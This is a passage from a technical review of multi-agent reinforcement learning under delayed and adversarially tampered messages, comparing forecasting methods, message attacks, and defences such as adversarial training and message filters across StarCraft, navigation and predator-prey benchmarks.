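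Gao and colleagues tried forecasting 0, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead in a predator–prey game with delays of up to five steps. Performance improved as the horizon grew to five steps and fell at ten. A forecast that is too short doesn't reach the time when the message arrives, but errors accumulate as the forecast gets longer. Choosing a good horizon therefore requires knowing the longest delay in advance. The observation format added to the errors because each predator lists its three nearest prey in order of distance. When two prey swap places in the list, the prediction can look badly wrong even if it has both movements right.

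### Results with delays of one to five steps

In the main tests, Gao and colleagues gave each message a random delay of one to five steps. The delay averaged about 1.6 steps in the easiest of four settings and 4 in the hardest. In Cooperative Navigation, eight agents had to cover eight landmarks, and each could see only its three nearest landmarks and none of its teammates. Each result below is the mean of four training runs. Navigation is scored by reward, and the two StarCraft maps by the percentage of battles won.

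| | Navigation, easiest | Navigation, hardest | 1o_2r_vs_4r, easiest | 1o_2r_vs_4r, hardest | 1o_10b_vs_1r, easiest | 1o_10b_vs_1r, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCMA | −1.70 | −1.89 | 87.5 | 63.3 | 92.2 | 73.4 |
| TGCNet | −2.08 | −2.56 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 66.4 | 44.5 |
| T2MAC | −2.23 | −2.53 | 37.5 | 20.3 | 33.6 | 25.0 |
| G2ANet | −2.24 | −2.94 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 44.5 | 27.3 |
| CoDe | −3.11 | −4.42 | 58.6 | 24.2 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
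| DACOM without TimeNet | −3.16 | −3.00 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 11.7 | 22.7 |

CDCMA performs best in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. More surprisingly, TGCNet, T2MAC and G2ANet, which were designed for channels without delay, all beat the two earlier delay methods, CoDe and DACOM, at navigation. But this is weak evidence against CoDe and DACOM. DACOM ran without its waiting module, because waiting within a step doesn't help when messages take whole steps to arrive. Gao and colleagues also had to reimplement CoDe, while they used official code for the other rivals.

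CoDe's own paper reports much higher win rates, such as 59.3% on 1o_10b_vs_1r with a fixed delay of three steps. The reimplementation won 24.2% on that map with delays that averaged about three. T2MAC also drops, from 55.3% in Song and colleagues' tests to 31.3% in Gao and colleagues' tests, so the experiments evidently differ in other ways and the reimplementation may not be the only cause of the gap.

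In a separate test, Gao and colleagues trained navigation agents on the easiest delays and ran them on the hardest. CDCMA's reward fell by 0.23, T2MAC's by 0.51, TGCNet's by 0.57 and CoDe's by 0.91. The size of CoDe's fall is very uncertain because its reward on the hardest delays had a standard deviation of 1.88 across four runs. DACOM's reward fell by only 0.13, but it started much lower. Its agents may have used messages so little that harder delays barely affected them. A baseline without communication would settle this, but Gao and colleagues report none, so nobody can calculate how much of the benefit of communication any of these methods retained.

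The clearest evidence that CDCMA tolerates delay comes from a third StarCraft map, MMM2, because CDCMA and TGCNet perform similarly there without delay, winning 89% and 84% of battles. Under the hardest delays, CDCMA still won 82%, while TGCNet fell to 59%. CoDe failed to learn the task, winning 3% even without delay, so its results on this map don't show how well it tolerates delay.

Gao and colleagues removed the parts of CDCMA one at a time in the navigation task, and performance fell most when they removed the forecasts.

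### Forecasting at the receiver

The receiver can also do the forecasting, which allows agents that are already trained to be protected. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) places a filter between the channel and a trained policy. Every message must have a timestamp. For each teammate, the filter keeps an estimate of features such as position and velocity, along with the estimate's uncertainty.

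When a message from three steps ago arrives, the filter predicts what the features should have been at that time. It then moves this prediction part of the way towards the reported values, depending on the assumed size of the errors in each. This is the standard Kalman filter correction. A learned model of the teammate's motion then runs the corrected estimate forward three steps, and the policy gets the result in place of the old message. The filter goes back to the corrected estimate before it processes the next message, so errors in the forecast don't build up. If messages stop, the forecast continues.

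In a simulated task where several agents jointly control a walking robot, the policy without the filter collapsed at even the smallest delay, while the policy with it kept the robot walking over a much wider range of delays. A simpler filter that assumed nearly constant velocity failed on this task, though it matched the learned model on another task where agents guide a shared object. In two games with discrete moves, the filter performed comparably to *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (2025), a method that retrains agents to cope with late observations rather than late messages. Mednikov and Gal also delayed observations from the simulator, so their tests don't show whether the filter could bring a learned message vector up to date.

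The model's predictions were worst in those two games, because a teammate's next move depends on intentions that its position doesn't reveal. A sender can forecast its own behaviour better, but it doesn't know when its message will arrive. If CDCMA messages carried a timestamp, the receiver would have the sender's forecast and also know how old it was. The hunter could then see that the scout's forecast was three steps old and use the entry for the current step, cell 6.

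## Tampered messages and training against them

An attacker can alter a message specifically to influence the receiver's decision, whereas loss, noise and delay occur regardless of what the message means to the receiver.

### Why a chosen change does more harm

Suppose a receiver prefers one action to another by a margin $g(m)$ that depends on the message $m$, a list of $d$ numbers. A small change $\delta$ shifts the margin to roughly

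$$g(m+\delta)\approx g(m)+\nabla g(m)\cdot\delta ,$$

where the gradient $\nabla g$ lists how strongly the margin responds to each number. A change of length $\epsilon$ that points straight against the gradient lowers the margin by $\epsilon\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. A random change of the same length typically shifts it by only $\epsilon\lVert\nabla g\rVert/\sqrt d$, and half the time in the receiver's favour. With 32 numbers, the chosen change is about 5.7 times as effective.

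Suppose the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 2. An attacker can close the margin with a well-chosen change of length 0.5, while a random change of length 1 reverses the receiver's preference only about 0.15% of the time.

Random errors also tend to cancel out. Suppose a robot takes 100 one-metre steps on headings from a teammate. If each heading has an independent random error of about five degrees, the robot ends up roughly 0.9 metres off course. If an attacker turns every heading five degrees to the left, the robot ends up 8.7 metres off course.

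Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, compared random noise with trained attackers under the same limit on the size of the change. (This is a different group from the one behind DACOM.) Every message was open to attack. In Hallway, agents start at random places in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same moment. In Gold Panner, only one agent can see the gold at first, and all the agents have to gather and load it together. These are the success rates, in percent, of teams that trained without attacks:

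| Task | Clean | Random noise | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 100 | 58 | 9 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 100 | 53 | 0 |
| StarCraft, 1o_2r_vs_4r | 81 | 73 | 26 |
| StarCraft, 1o_10b_vs_1r | 63 | 60 | 57 |
| Gold Panner, 4 regions | 88 | 86 | 38 |
| Gold Panner, 9 regions | 82 | 79 | 30 |

Noise lowered the team's success rate by eight points or less in four of the six tasks, but the trained attackers cut it by more than half in three of those four. The attackers had little effect on 1o_10b_vs_1r, perhaps because the team could win without relying much on its messages. A no-communication baseline would have shown whether it could.

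A message in Hallway is a single number, so the square-root argument doesn't apply there. The attackers must have gained their advantage by choosing the sign, size and timing of each change. (The limit in Hallway is a maximum, so the noise may also have been smaller on average than the attacks.)

### Two ways to model the attacker

**A gradient attack** needs access to the receiver's network. Let $a^*$ be the action that the receiver would most probably take on the true message. The attacker computes how the probability of $a^*$ responds to each number in the message, then moves every number a fixed distance $\eta$ in the direction that lowers it:

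$$\hat m=m-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_m P(a^*\mid\tau,m)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used to fool image classifiers. If the sender broadcasts its message, the attacker adds up all the receivers' probabilities before taking the gradient. The gradient is accurate only near the original message, so a stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. A cruder attack without gradients generates ten random messages and sends the one that lowers the probability most.

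Yu and colleagues tested all three, along with Gaussian noise, on TarMAC teams and found that noise did the least damage. But their gradient attack moved each number by 1, half the width of the allowed range, while the noise moved it by about 0.4 on average. Part of the difference in damage therefore comes from the size of the change, so Yuan and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that how the change is chosen matters.

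A gradient attack considers only the receiver's next action, so it may change that action without lowering the team's return.

**A learned attacker** aims at the team's return instead. Xue and colleagues give a captured agent an extra policy $\xi$, which receives the agent's history, its incoming messages and the message it was about to send, $m^{\text{out}}$. The policy outputs an altered message $m^{\text{adv}}$. Its training objective is

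$$\min_{\xi}\;\;\mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[\lVert m^{\text{out}}-m^{\text{adv}}\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term is the team's return. The second penalises large changes, which a defender could spot more easily, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much damage the attacker gives up to stay hidden. The captured agent otherwise acts as before. PPO trains the attacker by trial and error on the negative of the team's reward, so the attacker needs no access to the receivers' networks.

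Such an attacker can plan over many steps. When Yuan and colleagues watched recordings of trained attackers on 1o_2r_vs_4r, they found several distinct strategies. One attacker altered the scout's messages so that both fighters went to a false enemy location. Another made one fighter wander around while its partner fought alone. (Agents can also learn to mislead each other without any attacker, simply because their goals differ.)

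An attacker that targets every link at once is harder to train, because a team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)$ links. Yuan and colleagues split the work among $N$ virtual attackers, one for each sender, which share the goal of reducing the team's return. Each attacker changes only the $N-1$ messages its sender sends. On 1o_2r_vs_4r and Gold Panner, these attackers did more damage than a single attacker that controlled every link.

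### Measured damage

Xue and colleagues first trained each team on a perfect channel and froze its policies. They then picked one agent at random and trained an attacker to alter its messages. In Predator Prey with CommNet, the attacker's changes were close to random early in its training and barely affected the return. After training, they cut the return by 40% in the version without a penalty for failed catches and by 33% in the version with one. More training might have cut it further, because Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker when the return reached a preset threshold.

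On Traffic Junction, the attack lowered TarMAC's success rate from 99.9% to 87.2% on the easy map and from 94.9% to 88.8% on the hard one. In Das and colleagues' tests, cars without communication already succeeded 84.9% of the time on the easy map, so the attacked team kept only about 15% of the benefit of communication there. On the hard map it kept about 70%, though the reported uncertainty of seven points makes that figure very rough. Both estimates combine results from two papers.

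These are early results on old designs, but newer designs aren't safer. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, attacked T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whom to communicate with. One attacker learned to minimise the victims' reward. The other, with no training, replaced messages with random ones from within the valid range. These are T2MAC's success rates:

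| Task | Clean | Random messages | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 81.2% | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 87.4% | 37.7% | 30.1% |
| Traffic Junction | 91.7% | 43.6% | 45.8% |
| Predator Prey | 88.6% | 39.1% | 37.9% |

I2C did slightly worse throughout. Random messages did nearly as much damage as the learned attacker. They replaced the true messages entirely, while the noise in Yuan and colleagues' tests stayed within a limit, so this result need not contradict the earlier ones. A random change that large removes the useful content and may also add false information.

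On Traffic Junction, random messages did more damage than the learned attacker. An attacker free to send any valid message could also send random ones, so the strongest possible attack does at least as much damage as random messages. The learned attacker was therefore weaker than the strongest possible attack, and success rates against it probably overstate how robust the defenders are.

### Training the team under attack

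The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which a team learns while an attacker alters its messages. In its ideal form it solves a minimax problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;J(\pi,\xi).$$

Here $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of a team with policies $\pi$ under attacker $\xi$, and $\Xi$ contains every attacker that the threat model allows. The inner minimum gives a team's return under its worst attacker, and the outer maximum selects the policies for which that return is highest.

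No algorithm can solve the inner problem exactly for neural networks, so the attacker and the team take turns training, each while the other is held fixed. The trained team copes with the attackers it trained against, but it has no certificate, because that would require a proof covering every attacker in $\Xi$.

**Overfitting to one attacker** is the most common failure. Suppose an attacker swaps left and right in a scout's reports. The fighters can learn to swap them back, but this fails when a different attacker changes something else. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, Yuan and colleagues alternated between training a team and training a single attacker, and kept the attacker's earlier versions for the team to practise against. The team won 84% of its battles on a clean channel but only 28% against new attackers, hardly better than the 26% of a team without any defence. A team trained only with random noise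 won 51%.

**Lost clean performance** has two causes. Fighters that always swap "left" and "right" in the reports they receive will misread true reports once the attack ends. A team can also learn to distrust messages too much. Suppose that following a true message earns 10 points, following a false one loses 10, and ignoring messages earns 4. If 40% of messages in training are false, following them earns $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average, so the agents learn to ignore them. On a clean channel, they still ignore messages and earn 4, when following them would earn 10.

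Yu and colleagues found a small loss of this kind. Their adversarially trained teams finished tasks faster than TarMAC under strong attacks but slightly slower without an attack. The loss was much larger in Yuan and colleagues' two-corridor Hallway, where success without an attack fell from 100% to 52%. The standard deviation across training runs was 48 points, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others failed completely.

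**Unlimited changes** to every message prevent any training method from guaranteeing more than the best team could earn without communication. The attacker can send the same meaningless message to everyone at every step, leaving each agent with only its own observations to act on. The best team that ignores messages earns the same amount under any attack. The minimax value therefore equals the no-communication baseline, and ignoring messages is the best worst-case policy.

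Yuan and colleagues therefore call robustness to unlimited changes almost impossible and limit the size of each change. Every method performed worse when they raised the limit in tests without retraining the teams. A team can do better than the baseline even against unlimited changes if the attacker controls only some of the messages and the remaining messages or the agents' own observations contain overlapping information.

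### A varied population of attackers

MA3C, the defence that Yuan and colleagues propose, trains the team against a population of 20 attackers instead of one. It maximises the average return over the population $\mathcal P$,

$$\max_\pi\;\frac1{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{\xi\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,\xi),$$

so it isn't strictly a minimax method, and a team could score well while remaining weak against one of the 20.

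The population is useful only if its members differ, but comparing the attackers' networks reveals little about how their attacks differ. MA3C therefore compares the attacks' effects on the team. It runs the team under each attacker several times, and a network condenses the recorded episodes into a short vector. To train this network, MA3C has a second network predict the team's next state from its current state and the vector, so the vector has to contain information about how the team behaves under that attacker.

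At each round of evolution, the method picks a quarter of the attackers at random and trains them further. It compares each resulting attacker with the nearest existing one:

1. If the distance between their vectors exceeds a threshold, the new attacker joins the population and the oldest member leaves.
2. If they are closer than that, only the one that does more damage stays.

The team then trains against an attacker drawn at random for each episode, and the cycle repeats. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (2023) applies a similar idea to attacks on agents' actions.

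These are the success rates in percent on three of the six tasks. "Attacked" means the average over 20 newly trained attackers.

| Trained with | Hallway, two corridors: clean | Attacked | 1o_2r_vs_4r: clean | Attacked | Gold Panner, 9 regions: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100 | 9 | 81 | 26 | 82 | 30 |
| Random noise | 100 | 61 | 88 | 51 | 85 | 48 |
| One evolving attacker | 52 | 63 | 84 | 28 | 82 | 76 |
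| Population, no diversity rule | 98 | 57 | 86 | 54 | 81 | 71 |
| MA3C | 94 | 91 | 86 | 67 | 82 | 76 |

Without attacks, MA3C's success rate dropped by at most six points on any of the six tasks. Under attack, the diversity rule added 13 points on 1o_2r_vs_4r, but on Gold Panner MA3C did no better than training against one attacker. The published means and standard deviations for those two methods under attack are identical on both Gold Panner maps, which may be a copying error.

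Yuan and colleagues produced the test attackers with MA3C's own procedure, which favours MA3C. They took these attackers from five stages of training, so some were still weak, and they report the average result instead of the worst. In the three-corridor Hallway, the MA3C team succeeded 98% of the time against these attackers but only 79% of the time under random noise, where the team trained with noise succeeded 100% of the time. Training against strong attackers evidently doesn't cover every weaker disturbance.

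MA3C is also slow to train. On the smaller Gold Panner map, it took just over five days, compared with 30 hours for a single attacker and 9 hours for an undefended team. A smaller population might shorten training, since five attackers worked well on that map.

### Closing the most important channels

MA3C prepares a team for many kinds of false messages. Ma and colleagues instead try to make the team depend less on any single link. In the T2MAC teams they examined, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication, so an attack on a few links could do great damage.

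Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary that doesn't forge messages at all. It closes channels. A masking agent for each pair of teammates decides at every step whether to block communication between them in both directions, so the nine agents in the StarCraft task need 36 masking agents. Each sees the observations of the two teammates and a summary of their neighbours, in which nearby agents have more weight. The masking agents share a reward that rises as the team's return falls and as they close fewer channels:

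$$\hat r=\frac{1}{\sum_t\gamma^t\,(w_1 r_t+w_2 k_t)+c}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward, $k_t$ is the number of closed channels, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $c$ is a small constant. Without a penalty for closing channels, the adversary could close them all and never learn which ones matter. The formula works as intended only while the denominator keeps the same sign. In Traffic Junction, where rewards are negative, closing one more channel could push the denominator from just below zero to just above it, which would turn the adversary's worst reward into its best.

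Once the adversary has learned which channels matter, it keeps closing them while the team retrains its communication policy, so the agents have to find other routes for the same information. For T2MAC on the StarCraft task, the standard deviation of use across channels fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average use stayed almost the same (28.6 before and 28.4 after).

Against the learned attacker, retraining raised T2MAC's success rate from 27.8% to 60.4% on StarCraft and from 45.8% to 70.4% on Traffic Junction. Xue and colleagues' message filter reached only 33.2% and 47.4%, and Sun and colleagues' voting defence reached 37.6% and 50.8%. The results for I2C were similar. Against random messages, DMAC teams succeeded between 66% and 74% of the time with either method.

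Training with missing messages helps surprisingly well against false ones. This might be because it spreads communication over more channels, so each false message has less influence on the receiver. However, that explanation depends on how many messages the attacker can alter, and using more channels also gives the attacker more places to interfere.

DMAC also improved performance without attacks by 2 to 6 points in all eight combinations of method and task, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. Closing busy channels may have pushed the teams out of a poor solution, as Ma and colleagues intended, but the extra training could have helped too. Their main comparison doesn't include a team that trained for the same extra time with all its channels open. It also doesn't report the spread between training runs. Because it has no results without communication, it's unknown how much of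 the benefit of communication remained under each attack.

### Breaking the dependence between agents

A team can lose coordination even when no message is false or missing, if one part of the team can no longer tell what the other is doing. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) design an attack that exploits this in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents send no explicit messages and learn about each other only from what they observe, so the results are only indirectly relevant to communication faults.

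The attack, part of a framework called IBAL, splits the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$. It measures how much the second group's actions $a^{G_2}$ reveal about the first group's next observations $o^{G_1}$ and current actions $a^{G_1}$, given the team's history $\tau$:

$$I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1},a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t\big)=I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\,a^{G_2}_t\mid a^{G_1}_t,\tau_t\big)+I\big(a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t\big).$$

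The first term on the right is large when agents in $G_1$ can see what $G_2$ does, and the second is large when the two groups coordinate their actions. To reduce the first term, the attack sets to zero the parts of each agent's observation that reveal the most about the other group. To reduce the second, it replaces $G_1$'s actions, with some probability, with those least related to $G_2$'s actions. In a test on one StarCraft agent with seven teammates, the attack selected the parts of the observation that showed those teammates.

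During training, IBAL draws a new split for each episode. In practice, it hides the groups from each other in both directions, and it raises the probability of action attacks as the team improves. The equivalent for messages would be a radio network that breaks into two halves, each still working internally. Independent message dropout almost never produces this pattern. With eight agents split four and four, all 32 links between the halves would have to fail at once, and the probability of that at a drop rate of 0.2 is about $4\times10^{-23}$.

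Lee and colleagues compared IBAL with eight other training methods on six StarCraft battles, with five training runs each. Teams trained against gradient attacks, or against attacks that minimise the estimated value of actions, often did well against the kind they had trained on but much worse when IBAL's attack split the team. IBAL teams performed better across the tested attacks, and when one or two allies were missing from the start.

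Value-minimising attacks may have been weak opponents to train against. All these teams used QMIX, whose value estimates can be unreliable for actions the team rarely takes. An attacker that follows those estimates will often make a unit move back and forth, whereas IBAL's attack made it consistently retreat from its teammates.

Lee and colleagues also changed what IBAL does to the selected parts of the observation in training, then tested each team with one ally missing:

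| Change to the observation in training | Battles won, 8m | Battles won, MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Gradient attack | 38.5% | 77.6% |

Training with gradient attacks prepared agents least well on 8m, a battle with eight identical units on each side. Lee and colleagues suggest that altered observations still contain some information about the other group, so they disrupt coordination less thoroughly than zeros do. The test also favours training with zeros, because a missing ally leaves a gap in the observations much like the one masking creates. The three methods might rank differently in a test with false information about an ally who is present.

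## Judging and repairing individual messages

Adversarial training changes how a team responds to messages in general. A receiver can also test each message against what it already knows. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent receives a report that the target is at (1,1). If the agent has already searched there and found nothing, it can tell that the report is false.

How many forgeries this test catches depends on what the receiver has seen and what the attacker knows. Suppose a target stays in one of 100 cells, the receiver has searched 60 of them, and 30% of reports are forgeries that name a random cell. An accurate report never names a searched cell, so the receiver catches 60% of the forgeries. Among the reports that name an unsearched cell, the share of forgeries is still

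$$\frac{0.3\times0.4}{0.3\times0.4+0.7}\approx15\%.$$

An attacker that knows where the receiver has searched will name a cell the receiver has not searched, and the test will never detect the false message. The test is also weaker if the target moves, because the target may have entered a cell after the receiver searched it.

A receiver that suspects a message can repair it or give it less weight. Repair replaces the message with an estimate of the original, which can restore lost information, but only if the altered message still contains some trace of the original or the receiver can infer it from elsewhere. Giving the message less weight only limits its influence. If the message was true, repair can make it false, while too little weight only wastes information.

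### A filter that repairs messages

Xue and colleagues built a two-stage filter that repairs messages before the protocol combines them. In CommNet, this has to happen before averaging because the messages can't be separated afterwards. A detector $h$ takes one message and outputs the probability that it needs repair, and the filter randomly flags the message with that probability. A reconstructor $g$ then replaces each flagged message, while the others pass through unchanged.

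To train the filter, Xue and colleagues froze the team and the attacker and adjusted both networks to maximize

$$J_{\text{attack}}+\beta_1\,\mathbb E\big[\log h(y\mid m)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb E\big[\lVert m^{\text{out}}-g(m)\rVert^2\big].$$

The first term is the team's return under attack, which PPO improves by trial and error. The second rewards the detector for giving a high probability to the true label $y$, which records whether the attacker altered message $m$. The third penalises the distance between the reconstructed message and the original $m^{\text{out}}$. The designer runs the attack in simulation, so the labels and originals are available. Without them, training could settle on a poor solution because the space of possible messages is so large. The reconstructor also trains on unaltered messages, which it should output unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

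On the easy Traffic Junction map, the filter raised TarMAC's success rate under attack from 87.2% to 96.4%, recovering about 73% of the loss caused by the attack. On the hard map the rate rose from 88.8% to 93.2%, but both figures have an uncertainty of seven or eight points, so the gain may be due to chance. In Predator Prey, the filter brought CommNet's return close to its value without an attack. The filter also worked against two attackers in a StarCraft team of four, though it needed many more training steps.

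Both stages contributed to recovery, which was poor when Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator and when they instead picked at random which agent's message to repair. However, they did not test a filter that only deletes flagged messages, so the results don't show whether repairing messages is better than removing them.

Both networks take in only the message itself, without the receiver's observations. The filter therefore can't use the fact that a cell has already been searched, and a forged report that looks like an ordinary one can pass. Repair also depends on what the attacker leaves intact. In these experiments, the attacker either added its own vector $\delta$ to the true message or mixed the two:

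$$m^{\text{adv}}=m^{\text{out}}+\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad m^{\text{adv}}=(1-\omega)\,m^{\text{out}}+\omega\,\delta .$$

If $\delta$ follows a regular pattern, the reconstructor can learn to remove it. At $\omega=1$, nothing of the original is left.

This may explain Ma and colleagues' weaker results with the filter on T2MAC and I2C. When random messages entirely replaced the true ones, the filter raised success rates by only 1.1 to 8.6 points. Without an attack, it lowered them in six of eight cases, by at most 2.5 points. They attribute such a loss on the StarCraft task to the filter altering correct messages.

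### Populations of attackers and filters

An attacker can adapt to a filter that stays fixed. When Xue and colleagues froze the trained filter and retrained the attacker, CommNet's return in Predator Prey fell again, by about 30% in the version without a penalty for failed catches and by about 20% in the version with one. The original attack had cut it by 40% and 33%, so the filter had lost much of its protective effect.

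Retraining the filter against the new attacker would only restart the cycle. R-MACRL, the remedy that Xue and colleagues propose, treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is exactly the team's loss, and keeps earlier attackers and filters in use. Suppose there are two of each, and the team's returns are:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 | 30 |
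| Filter B | 32 | 38 |

With filter A alone, the attacker can hold the team's return to 30, and with B alone to 32. If the team picks A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8, its expected return is 35 whichever of the two attacks it faces. If the attacker uses each attack half the time, the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own mixture alone.

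R-MACRL builds up such a table in rounds:

1. It runs every filter against every attacker and records the average returns.
2. It computes the equilibrium mixtures for the table.
3. It trains a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers.
4. It adds both to the table and starts again, until new training no longer produces anything better or the rounds run out.

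As with other adversarial training, the equilibrium protects the team only against attackers in the table, and the training in step 3 may fail to find stronger ones.

The measured gains are modest. In the two versions of Predator Prey, R-MACRL achieved expected returns of 41.75 against 40.74 for a single filter (a 2% improvement) and 35.38 against 31.91 (11%). On two StarCraft maps with another method, NDQ, the gains were 8% and 9%. Xue and colleagues don't report how much damage a new attacker could do after training against the finished mixture, which would be the natural test of a defence designed for adaptive attackers.

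The Predator Prey returns are also surprisingly high. The first attacks stopped when the team's return had fallen to 23 and 20, drops of 40% and 33%, so the clean returns must have been about 38 and 30. With either defence, the team scored higher under attack than the original team did when it wasn't attacked. Either the filters also improved how the team played or the two experiments differed in some other way, so these returns can't show how much of the clean performance the defences preserved.

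### ADMAC's reliability weights

ADMAC, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes how much each message affects an agent's decision without altering the message itself. This requires a policy in which each message has a separate, adjustable effect. In most designs, a neural network mixes all the messages together, so it is hard to tell what each one contributed.

An ADMAC agent first uses its hidden state $h_i$, which summarises what it has seen so far, to produce a list of preferences with one number per action. It then produces a similar list for each message $m_j$, based on the message and its own current observation $o_i$. A reliability estimator assigns the message a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and the agent adds everything up:

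$$v_i=f_B(h_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,f_M(o_i,m_j),\qquad p_i[k]=\frac{e^{v_i[k]}}{\sum_l e^{v_i[l]}} .$$

$f_B$ and $f_M$ are the networks that produce the lists, and $p_i[k]$ is the probability of action $k$. Unlike Xue and colleagues' detector, the estimator uses $h_i$ and $o_i$ as well as the message, so it can learn to discount a report about a place the agent has already searched.

Suppose an agent has to choose between going north and going south. One teammate sends a true message in favour of north, and an attacker forges another in favour of south:

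| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own preferences | 0.5 | 0 |
| True message | 1.0 | 0 |
| Forged message | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total, both messages at weight 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Total, forged message at weight 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

With both weights at 1, the agent goes south with probability 82%. If the estimator lowers the forged message's weight to 0.2, the agent goes north with probability 71%. North becomes more likely than south once the weight drops below 0.5. The forgery still does some harm at 0.2, because the agent would go north with probability 82% without it.

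Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight always increases the probability of the action that the message favours most. If $a$ is the list of totals without the message and $b$ is the message's own list, the probability of action $k$ is

$$p[k]=\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{(a_l-a_k)+w(b_l-b_k)}} .$$

When $b_k$ is the largest entry in $b$, no difference $b_l-b_k$ is positive, so a larger $w$ makes the sum smaller and the probability larger. By the same argument in reverse, the action the message favours least becomes less likely.

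Adding up the lists also limits what an agent can learn. Suppose it should enter a corridor only if exactly one of two teammates is going in. If a message from either teammate alone tips the decision towards entering, messages from both tip it further, even though the agent should then stay out. In Yu and colleagues' three tasks, this restriction didn't reduce performance when there were no attacks.

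### Labelling messages by their effect

The reliability estimator learns from labelled examples. Yu and colleagues first train the policy without attacks, then run it and replace some messages with random ones and others with the results of a gradient attack. For each message, they find the action $k^*$ that the agent would most probably take if nobody had altered anything. The message counts as reliable if its preference for that action is above the average of its list:

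$$f_M(o_i,m_j)[k^*]>\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_M(o_i,m_j)[k],$$

where $K$ is the number of actions. In the example above, if north is the best action, the true message is reliable because 1.0 exceeds its average of 0.5. The forged message gives north 0, below its average of 1.5, so it is unreliable. The rule ignores who wrote the message. A forgery that happens to favour the right action counts as reliable, and a true message that favours another action does not. The training set contained about 300,000 examples.

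Yu and colleagues then tested the additive policy with and without an estimator, using attacks that altered each message with probability 0.3. Without an estimator, the policy performed about as well as TarMAC when the channel was clean and was sometimes slightly more robust to attack. The learned estimator made it considerably more robust, especially to attacks designed to change the agent's action. An ideal estimator that classified every message correctly did best, and the learned one came closer to that performance on tasks where it misclassified fewer messages.

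Yu and colleagues take the ideal estimator's success as confirmation that the labelling rule works. But that estimator uses information no deployed agent could have, because the labels depend on the action the agent would take with all messages intact. Keeping only the messages that favour this action largely reveals it to the agent. The result shows that better classification would help, but not how much of the gap a real estimator could close.

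The evaluation also used different attacks from those in training, a useful check against overfitting. However, none of the attackers learned by trial and error to get past the estimator, unlike the retrained attacker that learned to get past Xue and colleagues' filter.

### Comparing neighbours' messages with a Gaussian process

An older method, from *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), judges messages by how consistent they are with each other. It relies on nearby agents seeing overlapping parts of the world. Each agent sends an encoded version of its observation. A Gaussian process, a probability model for quantities that vary over space, learns how similar two agents' encodings should be, given their relative positions.

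The receiver compares three explanations for each message:

- **Truth:** the message agrees with those of nearby agents as well as the model predicts.
- **Plausible lie:** the message describes a realistic scene, but one unrelated to the sender's surroundings.
- **Implausible lie:** the message describes a scene that would hardly ever occur.

Bayes' rule gives each explanation a probability based on how well it fits. When the receiver combines its messages, it weights each one by the probability that it is true.

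In a simplified case, let each encoding be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model expect a correlation of 0.9 between the receiver and a close neighbour. The receiver's own value is 1.0, and it starts out 90% confident that the neighbour is honest. If the neighbour reports 0.8, confidence rises to about 97%. If it reports −1.0, confidence falls to about 0.3%, even though −1.0 would be an ordinary value elsewhere. For a distant neighbour with a correlation of zero, either report leaves confidence at 90%. (This compares truth only with a plausible lie.)

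Mitchell and colleagues tested four kinds of attacker. A faulty agent has no goal, and a naive one manipulates the team without considering that a filter might exist. A cautious one suspects a filter and keeps its messages within the normal range, while an omniscient one trains against the actual filter. In one test, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. These are their accuracies in percent, with one attacker among the six:

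| Filter | No attacker | Naive | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Judges each message alone | 74.5 | 73.3 | 54.0 |
| Gaussian process | 76.2 | 75.2 | 63.5 |

Judging messages one at a time was enough against the naive attacker, but hardly better than guessing against one that knew the filter. Comparing messages with each other preserved about half of the advantage over guessing. The method also needs a good upper limit on the number of attackers. In a team of eight with two cautious attackers, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two attackers and 57.8% when it allowed for only one.

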